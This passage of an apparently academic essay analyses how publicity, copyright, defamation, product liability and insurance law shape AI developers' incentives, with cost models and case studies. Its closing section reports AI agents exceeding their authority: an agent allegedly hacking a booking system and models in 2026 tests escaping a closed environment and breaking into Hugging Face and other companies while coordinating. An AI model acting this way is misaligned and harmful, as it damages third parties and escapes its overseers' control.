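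Entertainment interests were shaping publicity law long before voice cloning was possible. Rothman (2019), in *The Right of Publicity's Intellectual Property Turn*, links the right's change into a form of intellectual property to *Zacchini*, the human cannonball case. Bartholomew (2011), in *A Right is Born*, dates the right's vigorous modern form to the later twentieth century, when Americans began to think differently about fame.

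In a second essay, *The Political Economy of Celebrity Rights* (2017), Bartholomew argues that a coalition of interest groups pushed through the expansion of publicity rights in the 1980s and 1990s over the resistance of others, and that neither legal logic nor rising endorsement prices explains it. Judges who had once thought the right undemocratic became more comfortable with it as people came to believe that anyone might become famous, because it then looked less like a privilege for a few. Senator Blackburn makes a similar appeal in the speech that Chapman reports, where she presents NO FAKES as protection for "every American's voice and visual likeness".

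Actors began the campaign over digital replicas. In 2018, SAG-AFTRA's members' magazine announced a stepped-up fight over likenesses, and in 2020 New York protected dead performers from some deceptive replicas. Louisiana's 2022 act came about because relatives of the jazz musician Allen Toussaint objected to vendors selling T-shirts and beer koozies with his picture. The act also restricted digital replicas of living performers.

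*Digital Replicas* (Curren, 2024) lists replicas among the chief concerns of the actors who went on strike in 2023. Tennessee's music industry then obtained the ELVIS Act. According to National Law Review, the governor's office promoted the act by citing the industry's 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion contribution to the state's output. Both chambers passed it unanimously in under three months. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, points out that the text never mentions artificial intelligence.

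The lobbying had mixed results elsewhere. By Sheffner's count, legislators introduced broad replica bills in at least ten states in 2024, and three states with large entertainment industries enacted them. Montana enacted a version of Tennessee's act in 2025, but bills in at least twelve other states, including Texas and Georgia, had failed to pass.

The industry was divided. Sheffner (2024) told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that Congress would be "regulating the content of speech", although he accepted that some legislation might be justified. Studios have interests on both sides because they license stars' replicas and also make films about real people without their consent. His association later endorsed NO FAKES, as did OpenAI, Google and IBM. The bill's safe harbour for general-purpose tools gave the AI companies a reason to support it.

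This lobbying explains the statutes much better than the court cases. There is no sign that a union or label paid for Standing's suit or for Lehrman and Sage's. When Sheffner wrote in early 2026, he knew of no suit under the replica provisions of the five laws passed since 2020. The Presley companies brought their ELVIS Act claim against Suno that November, more than two years after the act took effect. The New York ruling rested on a 1903 statute, and the Berlin ruling rested on German case law. Korea is the exception, because the Seoul court applied a rule that the legislature had added in response to the music industry.

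### Support from both US parties

NO FAKES has Republican and Democratic sponsors in both houses and supporters outside the entertainment industry. The American Medical Association's *Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act; AMA urges Congressional approval* describes fake doctors promoting unproven treatments.

The NO FAKES Act is still not law. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts four versions in roughly three years. Chapman attributes Senator Cruz's objection in September partly to a feud with Blackburn over whether Congress should block state AI laws, an issue that has little to do with replicas. Negotiators had tried to combine NO FAKES with such a measure and with rules on children's online safety, and Cruz told President Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic path through the Senate.

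A bill can still pass after one senator objects. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn' Blocked* criticizes Cory Booker, a Democrat, for blocking Cruz's own TAKE IT DOWN Act when Cruz tried to pass it by unanimous consent. The bill became law the following spring. But bipartisan agreement has so far produced a federal statute on sexual images and none on cloned voices.

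### The same factors in other doctrines

| Factor | Likeness | Copyright | Defamation | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law covers the harm | Yes, for commercial use | Copying, but not resemblance | Yes | Disputed for chatbots in the US; doubtful in Korea |
| Victim can detect it | Often, by luck | Easily in outputs, rarely in training | Only if someone passes on the answer | The injury, but not always its cause |
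| Output proves the claim | Largely | If it reproduces the work | Falsity, but not fault | Rarely |
| No proof of carelessness | Usually | Yes | No, except for German injunctions | In principle |
| Injunctions and fixed sums | Both, with small sums | Both, with large sums | Injunctions, mainly in Germany | Neither, as a rule |
| Organised backers | Unions, labels, estates | Publishers, labels, studios | Few | Plaintiffs' law firms, state attorneys general |

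Copyright does as well as likeness law on most of the factors compared and better on the money a claimant can recover, which is consistent with the number of copyright suits. The usual explanation omits a factor that slowed copyright claims in the United States, the breadth of the defence. AI companies can argue that training is fair use, an open-ended exception that courts weigh case by case. A shop that clones a singer's voice to sell sofas has no comparable argument.

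Rothman (2025) argues in *Copyrighting People* that likeness law and copyright are converging, and that copyright already gives people some control over their identity, for better or worse. If so, future claimants may not have to choose between the two.

### Whether voice cloning simply came first

A simpler explanation is that companies could sell convincing synthetic voices before they could sell convincing chatbots. The dates support this, because lawsuits followed both kinds of product after similar delays. TikTok introduced its text-to-speech voice in late 2020, and Standing sued about five months later. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Walters sued about six months later.

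The order in which the technologies were invented seems to explain when the first suits were filed, but not which ones succeeded. Walters sued eleven months before Lehrman and Sage, and lost his case less than two months before their publicity claim survived. The elements of each claim seem to explain much of the difference in outcome. But two cases are a small sample, and Walters had suffered no loss, so a stronger defamation plaintiff might have done better.

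### Whether celebrities were easier to help

The other rival explanation is political: famous people get hearings, and legislators can act on their complaints more easily than on harms spread across millions of people. Blackburn and the Democrat Peter Welch held a roundtable with more than 20 artists on NO FAKES and a second bill (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable With Over 20 Artists Who Support NO FAKES*). *Right of Publicity, Identity, and Performance*, an article on the politics of publicity rights, treats the weaker protection of people who are not famous as a sign that lobbying has shaped intellectual property law.

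Rothman (2024) made a related criticism of the federal drafts, telling Congress that features of the early bills would defeat the aims of protecting performers' livelihoods and ordinary people's dignity. In *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, an interview with Popp, she worried about laws that turn people into a form of property.

The number of statutes is evidence against the celebrity explanation. According to Sheffner's figures, at least 45 states had laws on sexual deepfakes by September 2025 and twenty had laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2024, compared with five on performers' replicas. The Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024) shows that Cruz opened his case for the TAKE IT DOWN Act with a high-school student, not a celebrity, whose classmate had made a fake nude picture of her. Congress acted on cases like hers first.

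The schoolgirl, the singer and the politician in a fake campaign video can each name the harm and show it to a committee. Politicians also had a direct interest, since they were the likely victims of election deepfakes. Job applicants whom a hiring tool has marked down by a few points have no picture to show, and may not know that others were marked down too.

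## How liability changes what AI developers do

A company that sells voice cloning has to decide whether to check that its customers have permission to use the voices they upload. Checking costs money every year. If the company doesn't check, it may have to pay people whose voices its customers copied, and the amount depends on how many of them hear the clone, trace it to the company and win in court. Few will have evidence as good as that of the voice actors who sued Lovo, who could name the accounts that had bought their recordings.

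### The cost of care and the cost of claims

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. He proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A customer who uploads a recording to a voice-cloning company knows whether the speaker agreed, but a dishonest customer will ignore this, and the company can stop thousands of dishonest customers with one check.

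Judges had already used a similar comparison to decide whether someone was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the accident times the loss. A careful owner would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-100 chance of a $500,000 loss, because the expected loss is $5,000. The risk-utility test for design defects works in much the same way.

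Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, modelled how people respond to these rules. Under strict liability, a developer chooses the level of care that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x)·q·D

A developer that minimises its own costs chooses the spending on care, x, that minimises x + p(x)·q·D. Here p(x) is the number of harmful events, which falls as x rises, q is the chance that an event leads to a successful claim, and D is the average award. The developer keeps spending as long as another dollar of care saves more than a dollar of liability. The socially best level of spending minimises x + p(x)·H, where H is the real harm per event. The two levels match only when q·D equals H. When q·D is lower, the developer spends too little on care.

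Under a fault rule, a developer that takes the care a court demands owes nothing, which gives it a strong reason to meet the standard if it can tell what the standard is. Judge Cason's ruling for OpenAI in *Walters* left the standard unclear for chatbots. Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a fault rule gives a careful company no reason to limit the scale of a risky activity. A cloning service with a reasonable check would pay nothing for the clones that got past it, however many customers it added, whereas under strict liability it would pay for them.

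An invented example shows how much the result depends on q. Suppose a cloning service's customers make 10,000 unauthorised clones a year, and a consent check costing $400,000 a year would stop 90 per cent of them.

| | Clones of performers | Clones of private people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful claim | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average award | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Successful claims a year | 200 | 10 |
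| Expected liability without the check | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Liability the check avoids | $900,000 | $18,000 |
| Gain or loss from adding the check | $500,000 gain | $382,000 loss |

The company would add the check to protect performers but leave it out if its customers cloned only private people. If each private person suffers $2,000 of harm, leaving out the check allows $18 million of avoidable harm a year, 45 times the cost of the check.

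Even the performers get less protection than they should. After the check, 1,000 clones of them still get through, and each costs the company only $100 in expected liability. If human reviewers could catch 900 of those for $150,000, hiring them would save the company only $90,000 in liability, so it would decline. Yet if each clone costs a performer $5,000, the reviewers would prevent $4.5 million of harm.

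Larger awards would be of limited help. The check pays for itself once q·D exceeds about $44 per clone. At a 0.1 per cent chance of a claim, the average award would have to be over $44,000, and the $5,000 minimum in the NO FAKES bill is far below that. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell proposed dividing the harm by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay for it. For the private people, that would give ten claimants $2 million each and the other 9,990 nothing. American courts would be unlikely to allow such awards, since the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional.

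Raising the chance of a claim is more realistic. Claims would be more likely with subpoenas for uploaders' details, class actions, and rules that make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. If 5 per cent of the private people recovered their $2,000, the company's expected liability would be $1 million, and the check would save more than it cost.

The formula also leaves out legal fees, which an American defendant usually has to pay even if it wins. If each of the ten claims by private people cost $50,000 to defend, the check would save $468,000 a year and be worth buying. A developer may therefore react to a lawsuit long before any court awards money. This matters when interpreting what AI companies have done, because very few have yet lost a judgment.

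### What companies changed

#### Consent checks for voices

In January 2023, users of the message board 4chan used the voice generator ElevenLabs to imitate celebrities reading racist and violent texts. The company soon limited voice cloning to paying customers, citing misuse, before any known lawsuit against it. In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second sample, but withheld it from general release, citing the risk of abuse in an election year. It required its test partners to get the speaker's explicit consent.

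Most services chose a cheaper option. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, published its tests of six voice-cloning products. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked researchers to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript required the speaker to record a consent statement, and Resemble AI also had technical safeguards. Lehrman and Sage had sued Lovo ten months earlier, but their suit concerned the voices in its own catalogue. Someone whose voice a customer uploads has a weaker claim, so the formula would predict a tick box.

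#### Sora

When OpenAI released its Sora video app on 30 September 2025, it required consent for the use of living people's likenesses. Users recorded themselves and chose who could put them in videos. At first, they could include fictional characters unless the owners objected. After complaints from the film industry, chief executive Sam Altman promised owners control closer to the opt-in rule for likenesses, and proposed sharing revenue with those who allowed their characters to be used.

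Users got around the consent rule and made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston. On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and the main talent agencies, in which it expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Altman also repeated the company's support for NO FAKES. No court had ordered this, but Cranston could have relied on California's publicity law, and OpenAI had good reason to keep the union and the agencies from pressing for a stricter bill.

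#### Suno's licensed models

The clearest example of law changing an AI product comes from copyright. Suno settled Warner Music's copyright suit in November 2025 and promised new licensed models. On 9 September 2026 it released v6 and retired its earlier models, as it had agreed with Warner, according to Constantin (2026), *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*.

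Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) quotes Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, as saying that the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch". The training data consisted of licensed material and records of which of two generated songs users preferred. It included nothing from Universal or Sony, which are still suing Suno. Suno had also committed to watermarking and capped monthly downloads.

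The musicians' publicity suit cannot have prompted v6, because Isbell and the others filed it only about a week before the release. Other suits against Suno also involve much more money. One music publisher, Round Hill, sued in August for damages that it says could reach $1 billion. In July, a Munich court had ruled against Suno in a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA. Licensing the recordings reduces Suno's exposure to such suits but does little about the publicity claim, which now also covers v6.

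#### Blocked names

Companies have mostly responded to defamation complaints by suppressing answers. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he was convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to print his name. The same happened with the name of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation.

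Google went further in November 2025 and withdrew its Gemma model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Senator Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a rape accusation against her. Google said that Gemma was for developers and that other people had been using it to ask factual questions. Developers could still get the model in other ways.

Hood never went to trial and Blackburn had not sued, so the fear of a claim was enough to make developers act. Filtering a name takes almost no effort, but correcting what a model produces about someone is difficult, as OpenAI told noyb in the complaint about a wrong date of birth. Blocking a common name also makes everyone who shares it harder to look up.

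#### Children and teenagers

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, calling the change "a precedent that prioritizes teen safety". Fortune (2026) reports that the decision came during an FTC inquiry into chatbots' effects on young people. It adds that the families' lawyers had doubts about how the company would carry out the change and worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect teenagers who depended on the characters. Judge Conway had let Megan Garcia's suit proceed five months earlier, and senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. The timing is consistent with legal pressure, but it doesn't show whether the lawsuit, the inquiry or the bill mattered most.

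OpenAI acted faster. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, it published a post on how ChatGPT handles people in distress, explaining that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to share more. A week later it promised parental controls, which it introduced on 29 September. Parents could link their accounts to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from their behaviour.

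Five weeks is a short time for a lawsuit to change a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and no judge had ruled in the case. OpenAI may already have been working on some of these features. The publicity and the FTC inquiry, which covered OpenAI too, would have given it reason to act even if its lawyers expected to win.

American evidence law makes safety improvements less risky for developers. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a later improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. But a developer can still face claims over safety measures that work badly. Bernard and Hendrix report that the state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 call its safety measures a façade and complain that some are easy to get around.

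### Lawful speech that filters stop

A filter that blocks illegal replicas also blocks some legal ones, and the developer has little reason to avoid this. Suppose a company's image generator receives 1,000 requests for pictures of a politician, and the company earns five cents on each. Of these, 990 are for lawful jokes, and ten are for deceptive images that each carry $100 of expected liability. If the company refuses all 1,000, it saves $1,000 in expected liability and loses $50 in revenue. This calculation leaves out the value of the 990 jokes to the people who would have enjoyed them or learned from them.

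Studies of copyright takedowns suggest that this happens in practice. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a large sample of automated requests to remove material, mostly from Google's search results. They found that nearly 30 per cent were of questionable validity, and that about one in 25 targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work at all.

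Image and video companies have both tightened and loosened their limits on depicting real people. In March 2024, Midjourney blocked requests for images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump ahead of the presidential election. A year later, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw adult public figures unless they opted out, even though publicity law had become stricter. In October 2025, OpenAI paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained that some were disrespectful. The company acknowledged strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures but said families should have the final say. That gives heirs more control than many states do, because publicity statutes usually exempt satire and commentary.

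### Risk passed on by contract

Developers also write contracts that leave customers with much of the risk. OpenAI's consumer terms limit its liability to $100 or what the user paid over the previous year, whichever is more. Voice-cloning services require customers to promise that they have the speaker's consent, and often to cover the company's losses if that promise is false.

These terms do not bind the singer, who never agreed to them, but they may still weaken her case. The promise of consent helps the company argue that it did not know the clone was unauthorised, which matters under Tennessee's ban and the NO FAKES bill. The furniture shop owner's promise to reimburse the company is worth little if he has no money, so the deployer would still want to avoid having to pay her.

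Business customers have bargained for better terms on copyright. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers whose use of its Copilot products led to copyright claims, if they kept the built-in filters on. OpenAI made a similar offer weeks later. Microsoft's condition gives customers a reason to take care, and Microsoft gains from better filters because it pays when they fail. A similar promise covering voices would reward a cloning company that checks consent, because customers would know that a company able to pay claims had checked.

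### Insurers withdraw cover

Insurance could strengthen these incentives if insurers inspect developers' safeguards and charge less for good ones, or weaken them if every developer pays the same premium regardless of its care. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for the first approach.

Many insurers are considering a third course, excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued three optional exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them.

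| Form | Harms it excludes when generative AI causes them | Claims in the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Potentially all of them |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The cloned voice and the false conviction |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under product cover | The wrong dose |

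In standard policies, "personal and advertising injury" includes libel and violations of privacy, so the second form would exclude most of the harms that likeness and defamation law address. The exclusions apply broadly, defining generative AI as any trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

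Other insurers have written their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley's, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, excludes almost any use of AI, even a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-made. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG and Great American have also asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI, and that insurers cite the Wolf River case against Google as an example of the danger.

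It is not yet clear how many policies will contain these terms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends insurers' clients, told Insurance Journal that she expects rapid adoption, but that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk because customers dislike broad exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, argues that without them insurers might refuse to cover some businesses. The law firm Fenwick compares the change with the history of cyber risk, which insurers first covered by accident in ordinary policies, then excluded, and then covered in separate policies. S&P Global reports that specialist cover for generative AI has begun to appear, including a product from the start-up Testudo.

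The exclusions matter most to ordinary businesses that use AI and depend on a general liability policy, such as the furniture shop. Without cover, the shop owner is even less able to pay the singer, so it matters more whether the singer can sue the deployer or the developer.

No insurer will sell the largest AI developers enough cover. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put it much lower. OpenAI considered setting aside some of its investors' money instead, and Anthropic was already using its own funds towards its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, according to The Decoder. A large company that must pay awards in full itself should be more careful as a result. The incentive should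 be weaker for a small uninsured company, which can fail to pay.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how liability deters companies less when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. A company with $5 million in assets that might cause $50 million of harm has at most $5 million to lose, so it takes too little care. The problem is worse for companies that grow quickly on investors' money and have few assets of their own.

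Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehired its founders. Much of that money went to shareholders, so the owners had taken out much of the company's value before the lawsuit.

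Character.AI told the bankruptcy court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to support the business. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million.

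Liability alone did not ruin Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists figures from Adams's declaration, which 404 Media had reported. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. By August 2026, after switching to cheaper computing and cutting staff, the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Legal costs probably hastened its failure and may have deterred investors who could have kept it going.

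The sale shows how little of a failed company's value may reach the people it has harmed. At an auction in early December, a buyer called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The new owner could then run the same chatbots without being liable for what they did before the sale, and anyone with an unpaid injury claim would have to share the proceeds with the other creditors. Garcia avoided this because her case had already settled.

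On 20 November a coalition of state attorneys general objected to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on them. They cited cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy such models, including a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data from its Kurbo weight-loss app. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that deleting minors' chats is not enough, because a model may retain what it learned from them. Character.AI says it won't transfer the accounts or associated data of users under 18.

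Such an order would deter even a company with no cash, since its models are often the most valuable thing it owns and investors hope to sell them if the business fails. It would also reduce the money available to creditors, including any injured users.

Studies of polluting companies suggest that those with limited assets take less care. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, found that small companies multiplied in hazardous American industries as liability grew, and attributed this to larger firms avoiding the risk. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), by Pat Akey and Ian Appel, examined a 1998 Supreme Court ruling that made parent companies less likely to pay for their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. It found that the affected subsidiaries increased toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent, mainly because they invested less in pollution control.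 Large AI developers could produce a similar effect if they leave risky uses to thinly funded deployers. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, is one way to limit it.

### Evidence from other industries

No one has yet measured how liability affects the safety of AI systems, and companies have had too little time under the current rules for a good study. Research on liability in older industries has found mixed results.

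Reducing liability can make people less careful. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states that restricted lawsuits over car accidents and had drivers' own insurers pay instead. They estimated that these laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that patient safety in hospitals generally declined in five states that capped malpractice damages.

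Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found that caps on malpractice damages did not measurably worsen treatment in their data. But treatment did seem to improve where states changed the legal standard to demand better care from doctors. If the same is true of AI, a clear rule on what a chatbot developer must do, such as checking a challenged statement against its cited sources, might achieve more than larger awards.

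Liability changes the behaviour of users as well as makers. A 1994 federal law ended most claims against manufacturers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that accidents became less likely after a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the maker. But a pilot can inspect an engine, while the fan who asked a chatbot about a dose had less chance of spotting the mistake, and the singer could take no precautions.

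Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that customers' reactions and safety regulation already give makers of widely sold products good reasons to be careful, so lawsuits may add little safety at a high cost in legal fees. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that this underrated both how well lawsuits deter harm and the value of compensating injured people. The criticism only partly applies to chatbots, because buyers cannot easily compare how often two chatbots get a drug dose wrong, and there are few safety rules to make up for that. It applies even less to likeness and defamation claims, because the victims are usually not customers and cannot punish a company by leaving.

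W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally spent more on research into new products, except where those costs were very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that laws limiting doctors' liability reduced patents for medical devices, presumably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. Moderate liability for AI deployers could likewise create demand for consent checks and better models.

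*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) shows how liability can reduce innovation by driving suppliers away. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek failed and injured many patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly every case but spent heavily on its defence. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices.

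Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers of raw materials and parts unless they also make or sell the implant or fail to meet the agreed specifications. The safe harbour for general-purpose tools in NO FAKES follows similar reasoning, and a developer whose model runs inside thousands of services could ask for the same protection against claims like the fan's. The argument for shielding the developer is weaker, because an AI model supplies most of the words a patient reads, while DuPont's Teflon had little to do with the shape of the implant or how a surgeon used it. The developer can also often make the model safer for every service at once.

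## Which AI harms these doctrines are likely to reach next

The factors that helped voice actors win early can also help predict which AI harms courts will reach next. Courts should reach a harm soon if the victim already has a legal right and knows about the harm, the output proves it, a simple remedy exists and somebody organises the claimants. Few emerging harms meet all five conditions, so liability will probably reach some sooner than others.

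Cases so far support this only in part. Defamation meets several of the conditions, but claimants have won little beyond German injunctions and a settlement with Meta. Product liability meets fewer of them but has produced many more suits, against some of the world's richest companies.

Lawyers' fees explain much of the difference. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, often a third. At that rate, a $5,000 publicity claim with an 80 per cent chance of success brings an expected fee of about $1,300. A $10 million wrongful-death claim with a 10 per cent chance brings about $333,000, so a lawyer will take the death case even though it will probably fail. The size of the loss and the defendant's wealth predict which claims lawyers bring, and the five conditions help to predict which of those succeed.

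### Impersonation fraud

Suppose a scammer clones a student's voice from an online video, phones her parents and persuades them to send $8,000 for bail. Only the student has a likeness claim, because the scammer copied her voice, but her parents lost the money. All three have a good case against the scammer, but they will probably never find the person.

The parents could sue the voice-cloning company for negligence. They would first have to show which company's tool made the voice. That would be hard because few people record their phone calls. They would then have to explain why the company should pay for a customer's crime. Their best evidence would be that competitors already require speakers to record their consent.

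Banks will probably pay for losses from impersonation scams before AI developers do. A bank is easier to find than a scammer and better able to pay, but the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires refunds only for transfers the customer did not authorise. It therefore does not cover parents who send money to a scammer posing as their daughter. EU legislators provisionally agreed in November 2025 on rules that would make banks refund customers deceived by a scammer posing as the bank. That refund rule would not cover a scammer posing as a daughter, though a bank with poor fraud checks could still be liable. Korea's government announced in August 2025 that it wanted banks to compensate victims of voice phishing even when the bank was not at fault.

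A US Senate bill would instead make it a federal offence to use AI or other technology to impersonate a real or fictitious person for money, according to WGMD's *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*. That would help prosecutors charge scammers they can catch, but it would not return the $8,000.

### Money lost by an AI agent

According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details must bear any losses. American law mostly supports the bank. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave someone the means to make it and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. A customer could argue that software is not a "person" under the Act, but a court might then treat the transfer as the customer's own.

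She has a better claim against the company that provides the agent, because she has a contract with it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Customers claiming larger losses will face the provider's terms of use, which often cap liability at a small sum. EU consumer law lets customers demand a repair, a price reduction or a refund when a digital service doesn't work as promised, but leaves damages to national law. The new Product Liability Directive does not help these customers. In Korea, a customer could claim for breach of contract under Article 390 of the Civil Act, and the statute on standard terms voids any clause that excludes liability for gross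 negligence.

Financial losses caused by AI agents meet more of the conditions than they first appear to. The customer sees the loss on her bank statement, and the agent's log records each step it took, so the parties will mostly argue about what she told it to do. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes a draft that would set up a framework for people to appoint agents to act for them online. The framework could also clarify when an agent's acts count as its user's.

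### Biased decisions

In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the screening software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, held in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers that used its hiring software. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. US law sometimes lets claimants rely on the unequal effect of a hiring practice, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so the group could be very large. But in April 2025 President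 Trump ordered federal agencies to give cases based on unequal effect low priority, which leaves most of them to private lawyers.

Claims over health insurance should move faster. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that patients have sued insurers, alleging that AI systems improperly denied care their doctors had recommended. These patients have a refusal letter and a doctor who disagrees with it, whereas Mobley had to infer the software's role from the time an email was sent.

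EU equality law moves the burden of proof to the employer once a job applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination. Data protection law may help the applicant get some of those facts. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Koreans have had a similar right to an explanation of fully automated decisions since March 2024, but an employer could try to avoid it by having a member of staff approve each rejection.

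A statistical case needs to compare how the software treated different applicants, and an explanation given to one applicant does not show this. Regulators can demand the data, so they will probably lead enforcement in Europe and Korea. In the United States, group suits will probably end in settlements.

### The 2026 break-ins

Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Alston & Bird (2026) explain in a note to clients that such an agent may, without any malicious intent, exceed its authority in pursuing its goal.

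The same thing happened on a much larger scale in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some safeguards reduced, in a closed environment whose one outside link ran through third-party software. The models found a flaw in that software on 9 July and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and carried out about 17,000 actions there in under two days. The evaluator METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

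Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, and later disclosed a fourth incident. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left some of them connected. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

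The victims are in an unusually strong practical position because they are companies with lawyers, there are records of what happened, and the developers have admitted that their models did it. However, no law clearly fits their claims.

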